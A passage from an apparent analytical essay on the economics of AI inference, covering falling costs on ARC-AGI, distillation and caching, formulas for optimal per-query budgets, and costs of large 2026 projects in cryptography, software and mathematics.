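| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July 2026 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Ord's forecast was correct but much too cautious. By July 2026, AI could solve these puzzles for less than a hundredth of what a person would cost. The cost fell by a factor of 228,000 in the 19 months between o3's high setting and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

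The cost fell because both the price per token and the number of tokens fell. ARC Prize assumed $80 per million tokens for o3, while DeepSeek charged $0.27 per million output tokens, according to Willison. This price difference accounts for a factor of about 300. At DeepSeek's price, two cents buys at most 74,000 output tokens, so the model also used roughly 770 times fewer tokens than o3.

The cost fell faster than normal in this case because o3's high setting was extremely wasteful. It used 172 times the computation of the low setting to gain 12 points, and a developer could remove most of the cost by finding a way to avoid the extra samples. Vahdati and colleagues cite this waste as the main reason for the 390-fold fall in cost between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

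Starting from o3's low setting gives a fairer comparison. On that basis, the cost fell from $26 to two cents, a factor of 1,300 overall or about 85 per year, while the score rose by 13 points. The dollar figures for o3 are uncertain because OpenAI later released a different version from the one ARC Prize tested. But even if the assumed price was ten times too high, the cost fell by a factor of about 20 per year.

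The example is therefore evidence against predicting a long wait from the cost of a first demonstration. The first system to reach a new score may cost far more than the score requires, and the formula counts all of that excess as cost that ordinary progress has to remove.

### Why the decline could slow or mislead

Test scores may make cheap models look more capable than they are. *BDH-CQ* (August 2026) describes an extreme case, a system with only 150 million parameters, trained on ARC-style puzzles, that solves 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 problems for less than a tenth of a cent each. By the paper's calculation, this is about 11 times cheaper than the lowest setting of OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna model, which scores 34.2%. But Luna can also write programs and summarise documents, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cost of general ability. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview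 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so that model's score may overstate what it could do on unfamiliar problems.

Small models may also be brittle, performing well on familiar tests but badly on new kinds of task, which Epoch AI gives as a reason for caution about heavily distilled models. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* fit this concern. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind as ARC-AGI-1, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules and goals the model must discover.

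| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 is less than ten points behind the leaders on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test, but almost completely fails ARC-AGI-3, the newest. A user who judged it by ARC-AGI-1 would conclude that frontier ability had become cheap. Some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the test setup, since the highest scores depend on letting a model keep its reasoning between requests.

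There may also be a minimum size for a useful model. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however its developer distils it. The slow fall in the cost of reaching low GPQA Diamond scores is consistent with such a limit but doesn't prove one. If the cost came to fall by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 10, the final tenfold reduction would take more than four years instead of one.

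Chip shortages can raise the price of computation even as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Demand can grow much faster. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, for example, has recently doubled about every month. A company that runs out of reserved capacity may have to sign expensive short-term contracts, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. But a shortage has to keep getting worse to stop the cost of a given capability from falling. If the price of computation permanently doubled, the measured rates of decline imply that each capability would become affordable just three to five months later than it otherwise would.

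Prices can also differ from costs. On July 30, 2026, three weeks after introducing GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut the price of the Luna version by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and the price of the mid-range version, Terra, by 20%. OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also cites pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. An 80% fall in three weeks is too large to be explained by better chips, and OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin for some of it.

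OpenAI's comparison over a longer period is more informative. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says a task that cost a dollar on the leading models of a year earlier costs about six cents on Luna. This 17-fold fall is above Epoch AI's range, though OpenAI chose the comparison.

If companies sell below cost to win customers, prices will have to rise later. The investor Tunguz (2026) suspects that OpenAI temporarily subsidised its flagship model, then raised the price again, but he bases this on list prices, which don't show what the model cost to run. Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 suggest that its prices more than covered its inference costs. The end of a subsidy, like a chip shortage, would delay cheaper access once without changing how fast prices fall afterwards.

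### Why the frontier stays expensive

OpenAI's July price cuts excluded GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version. ARC Prize's tests show a similar cost divide between old and new capabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash can attempt a hundred ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for about $2. But GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 to run on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, where it scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

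Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a fixed test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. They had only five to seven record-setting models per test, so the range is rough. But combining it with the yearly decline in the cost of a given capability gives an estimate of how far ordinary users fall behind.

Let d be the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year, and g the factor by which the initial cost of the best performance rises. A capability that reaches the frontier a year later starts out g times as expensive, so the user waits log g / log d years longer for it. For each year of frontier progress, the capability that a user can afford on a constant budget therefore advances by

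1 / (1 + log g / log d) years

If g is between 3 and 18 and d is between 5 and 10, affordable capability advances 36% to 68% as fast as the frontier. The wait for each new capability to become affordable may still be only a year or two, but it gets longer with each generation.

Direct measurements are somewhat more encouraging for users. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running a test constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond but more than 80% as fast on the mathematics and software tests. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on those two tests, since it can improve a model without directly raising the cost of each use. In METR's data on software tasks, limiting the AI to a small fraction of the human cost barely slowed progress. Premise 4 therefore seems strongest for difficult questions of fixed length and weakest for software work.

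If spending on the best performance stopped growing, g would be 1, and ordinary users would progress as fast as the frontier but remain a constant time behind it. They would not catch up because cheaper computation also helps the laboratories at the frontier. A tenfold fall in the price of computation may let an ordinary user afford an older frontier result, but it also lets a laboratory use ten times the computation on its hardest problems for the same money.

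## Turning a recurring cost into a one-time cost

A laboratory that spends heavily on inference for a hard problem doesn't always have to pay again the next time. It can train a model on the answers, store part of the work, or reuse the result. The spending is then like an investment, and premise 1 of Ord's argument, that the cost grows with every use, is only partly true. The savings can be large. In one experiment, a single model kept 62% to 91% of the gain from running 50. But the savings depend on having many similar questions or many uses for the same answer, so they are small for problems that are new or concern only one person.

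### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the section on training and inference, used search to find better moves than its network would suggest, then trained the network to suggest those moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure:

1. From the current position, the program simulates a line of play. It favours moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
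2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates the chance of winning from there. The program updates its average estimate for every move along the line.
3. After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program picks a move according to how often the search visited each one.
4. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's shares of visits, and its estimates of winning come closer to the actual results of the games.

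Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the alternatives lose and spends 60% of its visits on that move. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess, so the same 1,600 simulations produce stronger play.

In three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At roughly 200 moves per game, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations, which had to be run only once. The thinking time per move stayed the same, yet within 36 hours the program went from random moves to playing better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

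The network learned only part of the search's ability. After a longer training run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, but only 3,055 when it played the network's preferred move without searching. In his Forethought essay, Ord puts the lower rating at roughly the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, the gap gives the version with search odds of about 200,000 to one, so anyone who wants the best play still has to run the search on every move.

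### Training cheaper language models on reasoning

Distillation can make a language model's answers cheaper in two ways. A smaller model can learn to reason like a larger one, which lowers the cost of each token. A model can also learn to answer without writing out the reasoning, which lowers the number of tokens.

In the simplest method, an expensive model (the teacher) generates step-by-step reasoning for thousands of problems. The developer discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer and trains a cheaper model (the student) to predict the rest, token by token. *The Distillation Game* (2026) did this with a three-billion-parameter student and reasoning from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student's score rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it trained on questions and answers alone. On the harder MATH problems,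 it scored only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% when it trained on questions and answers alone.

A method that takes more compute has the student write its own attempts while the teacher scores each token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, compares this form of distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same eight-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's AIME score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Alibaba had to develop the teacher first, but one teacher can train many students.

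A teacher model's reasoning can be stored and reused in many training runs. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), scoring the student's own attempts took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as training on stored reasoning. Those figures exclude the compute used to generate the stored reasoning, but a developer only has to generate it once, while a teacher has to score new attempts in every run.

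*Replay, Don't Resample* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train a separate expert model for each subject, then distil the experts into one. The paper's own method reuses the records of the experts' training and merges the experts with about a seventh of the computation that training them took.

*Neural Thickets* (2026) provides the clearest measurement of a recurring cost becoming a one-time cost. Its method runs 50 variants of a model on every question, so each answer takes about 50 times as much compute. The paper then trains a single model on 25,000 of the variants' responses.

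| Model size | Original score on GSM8K | 50 variants | One distilled model | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 58.8% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 91% |
| 3 billion parameters | 79.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 62% |

The distilled model saves 49 responses per question, so it makes up for the 25,000 responses after about 510 questions, not counting the compute used for training.

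Removing the written reasoning altogether works best on narrow tasks. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026) trained a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits without writing the intermediate steps. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 95%, slightly above the 93% of the teacher model, which did write the steps, and it used an eighth as many tokens as the teacher. With a general-purpose model of 11 billion parameters, the same approach raised accuracy only from 1% to 17%.

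In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to practical decisions, such as which tool to use or where to route a request. They had a reasoning model work through about 135,000 questions, then used its final probabilities for the possible answers as training data. The resulting model answers in a median of 0.09 seconds without generating any tokens, and it leads a ranking of 225 such models, but it can only choose from a list of options. The ranking also excludes models that reason before answering, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of reasoning the resulting model kept.

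### What distillation loses

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's main test score while losing other qualities that made the teacher reliable, such as robustness or well-calibrated confidence. Snell gives an early example with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly copied its style. More imitation data barely improved their test results and worsened their factual knowledge.

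Reasoning models show similar losses. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled models declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, though they should usually have said they didn't know. They gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary versions of the models, but protected private information better. Some of these faults may come from the teacher models. The faults can bring back part of the recurring cost, because users have to check a less reliable model's answers more often.

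A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because a small student may be unable to follow a much stronger model's correct solutions (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026). The student also needs to see the teacher's reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student that learned to operate websites completed 41.5% of tasks after training on full reasoning, 33.6% after training on actions alone, and only 27% to 31% after training on reasoning cut off partway. A company that hides its model's reasoning therefore makes the model harder for competitors to distil.

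Distillation works best where a computer can check the answers, because otherwise the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. The earlier formula for imperfect checkers applies to training examples as well. If the teacher is right in 10% of its attempts and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, 92% of the examples that pass are correct, but this falls to 36% if the checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones. A developer can therefore distil expensive reasoning more safely in mathematics or programming than in business strategy.

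### Repeating the process

In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests that developers might apply AlphaGo Zero's procedure to language models. A model would reason at length, and a new model would learn to give the same answers without the reasoning, then reason at length about harder problems. If this worked for many rounds, capability could keep rising with no increase in inference per query. Ord doubts it will be this easy, because progress might soon stop, each round might take too long, or each new model might need many more parameters.

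Experiments support the first doubt. In *EvoCoT* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained on its own reasoning improved from 63.6% to 66.7% in two rounds and gained nothing in the third. A larger model rose from 51.2% to 53.5%, then slipped to 52.9%. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds on a small model. With two older methods, the model improved at first and then got worse, possibly because it trained too much on easy problems. With the paper's own method, which collects more hard problems, the model kept improving, but by less each round.

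The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so AlphaGo Zero could produce as many new positions with reliable results as it needed. Language models, however, have a limited supply of hard problems with answers a computer can check. Leading companies can afford to create far more of these problems than academic researchers, so their models may improve for more rounds.

Repetition can also increase the cost of each answer. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one model as both student and teacher, and gave only the teacher the correct solution. When the teacher improved along with the student, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 66% on competition mathematics, compared with 30% when the teacher stayed fixed. But the model also checked and revised its work more, which made its answers longer. Extra training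 on shorter solutions cut the average length by only 8%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, the method scored 35%, which was 6.6 points more than the fixed-teacher method scored with a similar number of tokens. Much of the benefit of the one-time training was an ability to make good use of more tokens on each query.

### Preparing before the question arrives

A provider can also do some of the work on a document once and spread the cost over all the questions about it. The simplest way is prompt caching, the same storage of intermediate results that saves agents from rereading their history. If a hundred employees ask about the same handbook, the model can process the handbook once and then read only the new question each time. The intermediate results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so they can be reused only if the text up to that point is identical. A small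 change at the start of the handbook makes the model process all of it again. Caching saves only on reading, so the provider still pays for the reasoning behind each answer.

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) also had the model do some of its reasoning before the question arrived. The model studies a document, predicts what people may ask, and rewrites the document to include conclusions that could help. When a question arrives, it works from the rewritten version with a much smaller reasoning budget. To test this, the researchers split mathematics problems into background information and a question. For one problem, the model first saw the rules of a game in which players remove counters from a stack, and was later asked which starting stacks let the second player win.

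The prepared models needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school mathematics and 18% on AIME problems. The benefit was small for OpenAI's o1, and preparation helped less when the question was hard to predict from the document. On a software task that tested whether the model edited the right files, preparation saved about a third of the tokens at small budgets, but ordinary reasoning did better at large ones.

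With ten questions per document, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. This result assumes that tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting as they do beforehand. Let S be the number of tokens used in preparation, n the number of questions, b the number of tokens per answer after preparation, and t the relative price of tokens while a user waits. Then

average cost per question = S/n + t·b

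The table shows how much the price assumption matters. Each figure is the cost relative to answering without preparation, assuming that an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens and that 20,000 tokens of preparation reduce this to 200. These assumptions reproduce the reported saving at ten questions.

| Questions per document | Waiting tokens cost ten times as much | All tokens cost the same |
|---|---|---|
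| 1 | 2.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.4 |

At equal prices, preparation only pays for itself after 25 questions. Preparation could realistically be priced lower, because it can wait until chips are idle. But however many questions people ask, the cost in this example can't fall below a fifth of the original, because each answer still takes 200 tokens.

### Results that many people use

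Sometimes the answer itself is reusable, and nobody needs to run the model again. If finding a result costs C and people use it n times, then

cost per use = C/n

As with training, the amortised cost of inference is its total cost divided by the number of times the result is used. Suppose a proof takes $1 million of inference and leads to a faster method that software uses ten million times. The proof costs ten cents per use. A medical consultation that takes $2 of inference costs 20 times as much per use, because the advice depends on one patient's symptoms, history and test results and is used only once.

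Programs and designs, like the proof, can be reused once they are found. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, GPT-4o solved about 10% of puzzles in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. After it found and stored a short program that solves such puzzles, it solved 99%. An improvement to the software that runs AI models is especially valuable because it lowers the cost of every later query.

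Reuse also raises Ord's limit on computation per query. If n people each pay p for the same result, the limit rises from p/k to np/k units of computation, where k is the cost of a unit. Ord notes that a developer that wanted the answer to just one question could generate trillions of tokens before adding much to the total computation spent on the model. At the late-2026 price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a trillion output tokens would cost $40 million, which is far too much for an ordinary query but could be reasonable for a drug design that helps millions of people.

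Somebody still has to pay C before knowing n, and may not be able to charge everyone who benefits. A company can sell a program or patent a drug, but it can't charge people for using a theorem. Reuse also takes work. A doctor can apply the same treatment guideline to thousands of patients, but has to work out whether it suits each one.

### Recurring costs that remain

For some problems, none of these methods works. A new problem has no stored answer, and a distilled model may fail on it because it differs from the training examples. When a problem is particular to one person or situation, n is 1. When the facts change quickly, as in a market analysis that is out of date within an hour, few people can use the result in time. Privacy also limits sharing, since a provider can't normally give one company's contract analysis to another. A large company can still spread the cost of preparing its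 own documents over thousands of employees.

Even where these methods work, the saving may be temporary. If each important new capability again needs much more inference, users who are content with existing capabilities keep the saving, but those who want the new one face another large recurring cost. This would fit the rising cost of the best performance described in the previous section.

AlphaGo Zero shows that this pattern isn't inevitable, since it improved for weeks with the same search time per move. Language models may also come to need far fewer tokens for tasks that once took long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning they can do in a single pass, before they write anything, seems to be growing exponentially. But this growth doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning and may depend on larger models, in which case each remaining token would cost more.

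## Which tasks justify a large budget per query

Premise 5 of Ord's argument is that most users will not pay ten or a hundred times as much for an answer that took ten or a hundred times the computation. Because returns are logarithmic, refusing to pay is sensible even for users who can afford it, if the answer is worth no more than before. But the best budget rises with the value of the answer. In 2026, some projects in cryptography, software and mathematics each used between $100,000 and several million dollars of inference. These tasks were hard and valuable, and a computer could check most of the results.

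### The best budget under logarithmic returns

Suppose a correct answer is worth V dollars to the user and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the chance of success is s + b·log₁₀(C), spending C dollars on the answer gives a net value of

V·(s + b·log₁₀(C)) − C

One more dollar raises the chance of success by b/(C·ln 10), where ln 10 is about 2.3. The user should keep spending until this gain, multiplied by V, is worth exactly a dollar, which gives

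best C = b·V / ln 10

Ord calls it typical for each tenfold increase in computation to add 30 percentage points to accuracy. In that case b is 0.3, and the best budget is about 13% of V, the value of a correct answer. That is $1.30 for an answer worth $10 and $130,000 for one worth $1 million.

The price of computation doesn't appear in this formula, so the best amount to spend stays the same if computation becomes ten times cheaper. The user gets ten times as much computation for the same money, and the chance of success rises by 30 points. Ord guessed that providers could use ten times the inference per query only once the cost per token had fallen tenfold, and the formula gives the same result for a question of constant value. Spending ten times as much makes sense only if the answer becomes ten times as valuable or the curve ten times as steep.

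The formula fails outside the straight part of the curve, where the S-curve from the section on logarithmic returns is more realistic. If q is the chance of success at the chosen budget and r is the steepness of the curve, the best budget is

best C = r·q·(1 − q)·V

When r is 0.6, this is at most 15% of V, and it shrinks as success becomes nearly certain. The table compares the two formulas for the earlier example, where one cent buys a 20% chance of success and a dollar buys an 80% chance.

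| Value of a correct answer | Best budget, straight line | Best budget, S-curve | Chance of success on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.013 | $0.009 | 19% |
| $1 | $0.13 | $0.15 | 56% |
| $10 | $1.30 | $0.97 | 80% |
| $1,000 | $130 | $22 | 96% |
| $1 million | $130,000 | $1,700 | 99.7% |

A valuable answer therefore justifies a large budget only if the question is also hard. In the last row, $1,700 makes the model almost certain to succeed. If a 50% chance of success cost $10,000 instead of ten cents, the best budget for a $1 million answer would be about $97,000.

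The best budget depends as much on the slope as on the answer's value. At the slopes AISI measured with large token budgets, it would be about 5% of the answer's value on FrontierMath, 3% on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.04% on the medical questions in HealthBench. Good medical advice may be worth $1,000 to a patient, but at that slope the best budget would be only 43 cents, because more computation hardly improves the advice.

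### Wrong answers and the cost of checking

Some wrong answers do harm. If the user can't recognise a wrong answer and acting on it costs L dollars, a correct answer both gains V and avoids L, so the best budget on the straight line rises to b·(V + L)/ln 10. But the AI is only worth using if its chance of success is above

(L + C) / (V + L)

Suppose a correct answer is worth $10. If an error also costs $10, the best budget doubles to $2.60, and the model has to be right 63% of the time to break even. If an error costs $40, the best budget is $6.50 and the model has to be right 93% of the time, which is beyond the straight part of the curve. Costly errors therefore justify a larger budget if the model does the task well, but if it is unreliable, they are a reason not to use it for that task.

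Checking the answers avoids this loss. If the user can recognise a correct answer and retry after a failure, the natural measure is the cost per correct answer, which Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define as the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that succeeds one time in five needs five attempts on average. If a person has to check every attempt at a cost of H, the formula becomes

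cost per correct answer = (C + H) / q

The table applies this to the same example.

| Budget per attempt | Chance of success | Free checking | $0.10 per check | $5 per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 20% | $0.05 | $0.55 | $25.05 |
| $0.10 | 50% | $0.20 | $0.40 | $10.20 |
| $1 | 80% | $1.25 | $1.38 | $7.50 |

When checking is free, making many cheap attempts costs the least. When each check takes $5 of somebody's time, spending a dollar on every attempt is better because fewer wrong answers need checking. The formula assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, which makes cheap attempts look better than they are. In METR's tests, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the longer tasks, which makes the cost per correct answer on those tasks infinite.

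The same logic applies to steps within a task. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* recommends judging cost over the whole task, because a short response that omits something the agent needs can lead to more calls later.

Erol and colleagues compared ten models released up to early 2025, and assumed that a human expert would do any problem that a model could solve only at a higher cost than the expert. On AIME problems, the average cost of a correct answer was $2.03 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini available and $14.01 with the ordinary model GPT-4o. But on two-digit addition, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as a small model from Meta. Taking a majority vote and having the model revise its own work, two common ways of spending more on an answer, rarely improved results enough to justify their cost.

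### Dividing a budget among many questions

A company with thousands of questions must decide which ones to give more attempts. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt and has already had k attempts, one more raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^k. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that gives each attempt to the question where this gain is largest.

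Suppose the model solves one question on 50% of attempts, another on 5% and a third on 0.1%. The first four attempts should go to the easiest question, and the next ten to the middle one. The hardest question should get its first attempt only after nine attempts at the easiest and 77 at the middle one.

This assumes that all three answers are worth the same. If they aren't, the company should multiply each gain by the value of the answer and stop when the result is less than the price of an attempt. If an answer to the hardest question is worth $1 million, even a 0.1% chance of getting it justifies paying up to $1,000 for the first attempt.

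Many published methods give harder questions more computation. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) surveyed eight papers on such methods and found that five included easier tests on which this policy is close to the best. The policy becomes wasteful with weak models, difficult questions or small budgets, because much of the computation goes to questions the model will not solve anyway. When no program can check the answers and there is no reliable estimate of difficulty, no rule is likely to do much better than dividing the budget equally, according to the paper.

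Software can make these decisions for each query. *CoBa* (2026) chooses between generating another answer, checking the existing ones and stopping. Its checks range from finding the most frequent answer to asking a strong, expensive model. It weighs expected performance against cost, using a setting for how much cost matters. That setting corresponds to 1/V in the notation above, so somebody still has to decide what a correct answer is worth. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trains a model to decide how thoroughly to check an answer to a financial question, based on the past accuracy and cost of each level of checking.

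### What makes a task worth the money

The value V can't be higher than the cost of getting the same answer another way. If a person would do a task for $120, an AI's answer is worth at most $120 to the buyer, and the best budget on the straight line is at most $16. The budget can therefore be large when a person would charge a lot for the task. When no person can do the task, only the usefulness of the result limits V.

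Reuse raises V, as the previous section explained. Urgency raises it too, because many agents working at the same time can finish sooner. If each day of delay costs a company $10,000, finishing 30 days earlier is worth $300,000, even if a person could eventually have produced the same work.

When results are easy to check, a user can try many approaches and keep only those that work. The essayist benn, in *Brute intelligence*, suggests that long-running agents will suit mathematics, software, drug development and some areas of finance for this reason. Drug development fits less well than the others because it takes years of trials to find out whether a drug works in patients, while a computer can check a proof in hours. A company can afford a lot of inference to find one good candidate, but not to test thousands of poor ones.

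Most everyday queries have few of these features. If a chat answer is worth five cents to the user, the best budget is 0.65 cents, which buys about 160 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a short answer with no reasoning. Somebody searching for a fact can usually tell at once whether the answer helps, and can ask again for almost nothing. A traveller translating a menu gets a good enough result from the first attempt, so spending more adds little value. Translating a contract can justify a larger budget, because a mistranslated clause may cost far more than the translation.

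### What large projects cost in 2026

Several projects from 2026 have published or estimated costs.

| Project | Inference cost | Time | How people checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Reportedly under $1,000 | – | Outside mathematicians, one week |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | About $100,000 | 60 hours | Running the attack |
| Attack on a weakened version of AES | About $100,000 | About a week | Two researchers, nearly a month |
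| Rewrite of the Bun software | About $165,000 | 11 days | Tests with a million assertions |
| Navier–Stokes problem | "Millions of dollars" | 88 hours | Computer-checked proof, 17 more hours |

The two attacks on encryption methods cost about the same to find, but one cost much more to check than the other. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found both. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Claude found a hidden symmetry that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the estimated work of an attack from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack came with code that runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, according to the cryptography blog post *Some notes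 about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

The other attack was on seven of the ten rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is impractical, so people had to check the mathematics instead of running the attack. Anthropic's researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, spent several hundred hours learning enough to confirm the result and write the paper. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would cost $45,000, almost half as much as the inference.

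These results are hard to value in dollars, and neither affects a system in use. But finding the weakness in HAWK before anybody relied on it could easily be worth more than $100,000, since replacing a signature scheme after millions of devices have adopted it would cost far more. The result is also useful to everybody who might have adopted HAWK.

Software projects are easier to value because people regularly pay for similar work. Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript code, in another programming language. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year, during which it could not have fixed bugs or added features. Three engineers working for a year at $120 an hour would cost about $720,000, and the inference cost about 23% of that. The work also finished almost a year earlier.

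Willison (2026) reports the rewrite's token counts, which show how the cost breaks down. The total cost matches prices of $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million cached input tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 5.9 billion | $59,000 |
| Stored input | 72 billion | $72,000 |
| Output | 690 million | $34,500 |

Output made up a fifth of the bill. Without the discount for stored text, the project would have cost about $814,000, more than the hypothetical team of three would have cost. The project was practical because an existing test suite with a million assertions could check the new code. Nobody could have carefully reviewed over a million lines in 11 days. The new version has run in Anthropic's coding product since June 2026, and Willison reports that hardly anybody noticed the change.

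### The price of a proof

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, its researcher Noam Brown asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Cost figures are available only for other mathematical results, and they vary enormously.

The unit distance problem is at the low end of spending. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. AI Productivity's *GPT-Next Solves an 80-Year-Old Math Problem for Less Than $1,000* reports the inference cost second-hand, so the figure in its title is weak evidence. Begin Proof's podcast episode *Noam Brown* reports that a team of outside mathematicians took a week to check the construction. Three mathematicians working 40 hours each at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, so checking probably cost far more than inference.

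OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is at the high end of spending on a single problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once used around 130 billion output tokens to show that the equations can break down. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

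OpenAI used an unreleased model, so its tokens have no list price. Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

The other 170 billion tokens belong in the cost per correct answer, because OpenAI didn't know in advance which problem its agents would solve. The agents also solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, so the $15 million averages $7.5 million per result. But the Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours would come to 880,000. Problems that look similar can therefore differ in cost by a factor of more than a hundred, which makes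 it hard to set the right budget beforehand. OpenAI dealt with this by starting on many problems and moving agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result made it look promising.

The Navier–Stokes problem carries a $1 million prize, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. If the prize were the only benefit, the best budget on the straight line would be $130,000. For a result worth $50 million, it would be $6.5 million. OpenAI doesn't plan to claim the prize, and said it wanted to test its new model and inform the public about the pace of progress. Speed also mattered, because OpenAI had heard rumours that others had solved two such problems. One agent would have needed about a century to do 880,000 hours of work.

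Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, argues that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. This is a fair objection to using the Navier–Stokes run as evidence of demand, because the buyer was also the seller. The same is partly true of the Anthropic projects, as Willison points out that Sumner works for Anthropic and didn't have to pay for the tokens. These projects show that large budgets can produce valuable results, but they are weaker evidence of what an independent customer would pay.

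### Does willingness to pay rise with capability?

In the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord thought it would be very hard to get users to pay 100 times as much for each query. A critic replied that it wouldn't be hard at all, because reinforcement learning would let models do longer and more complex tasks, which are worth much more. The critic also expected inference to remain cheaper than hiring a person for the same task.

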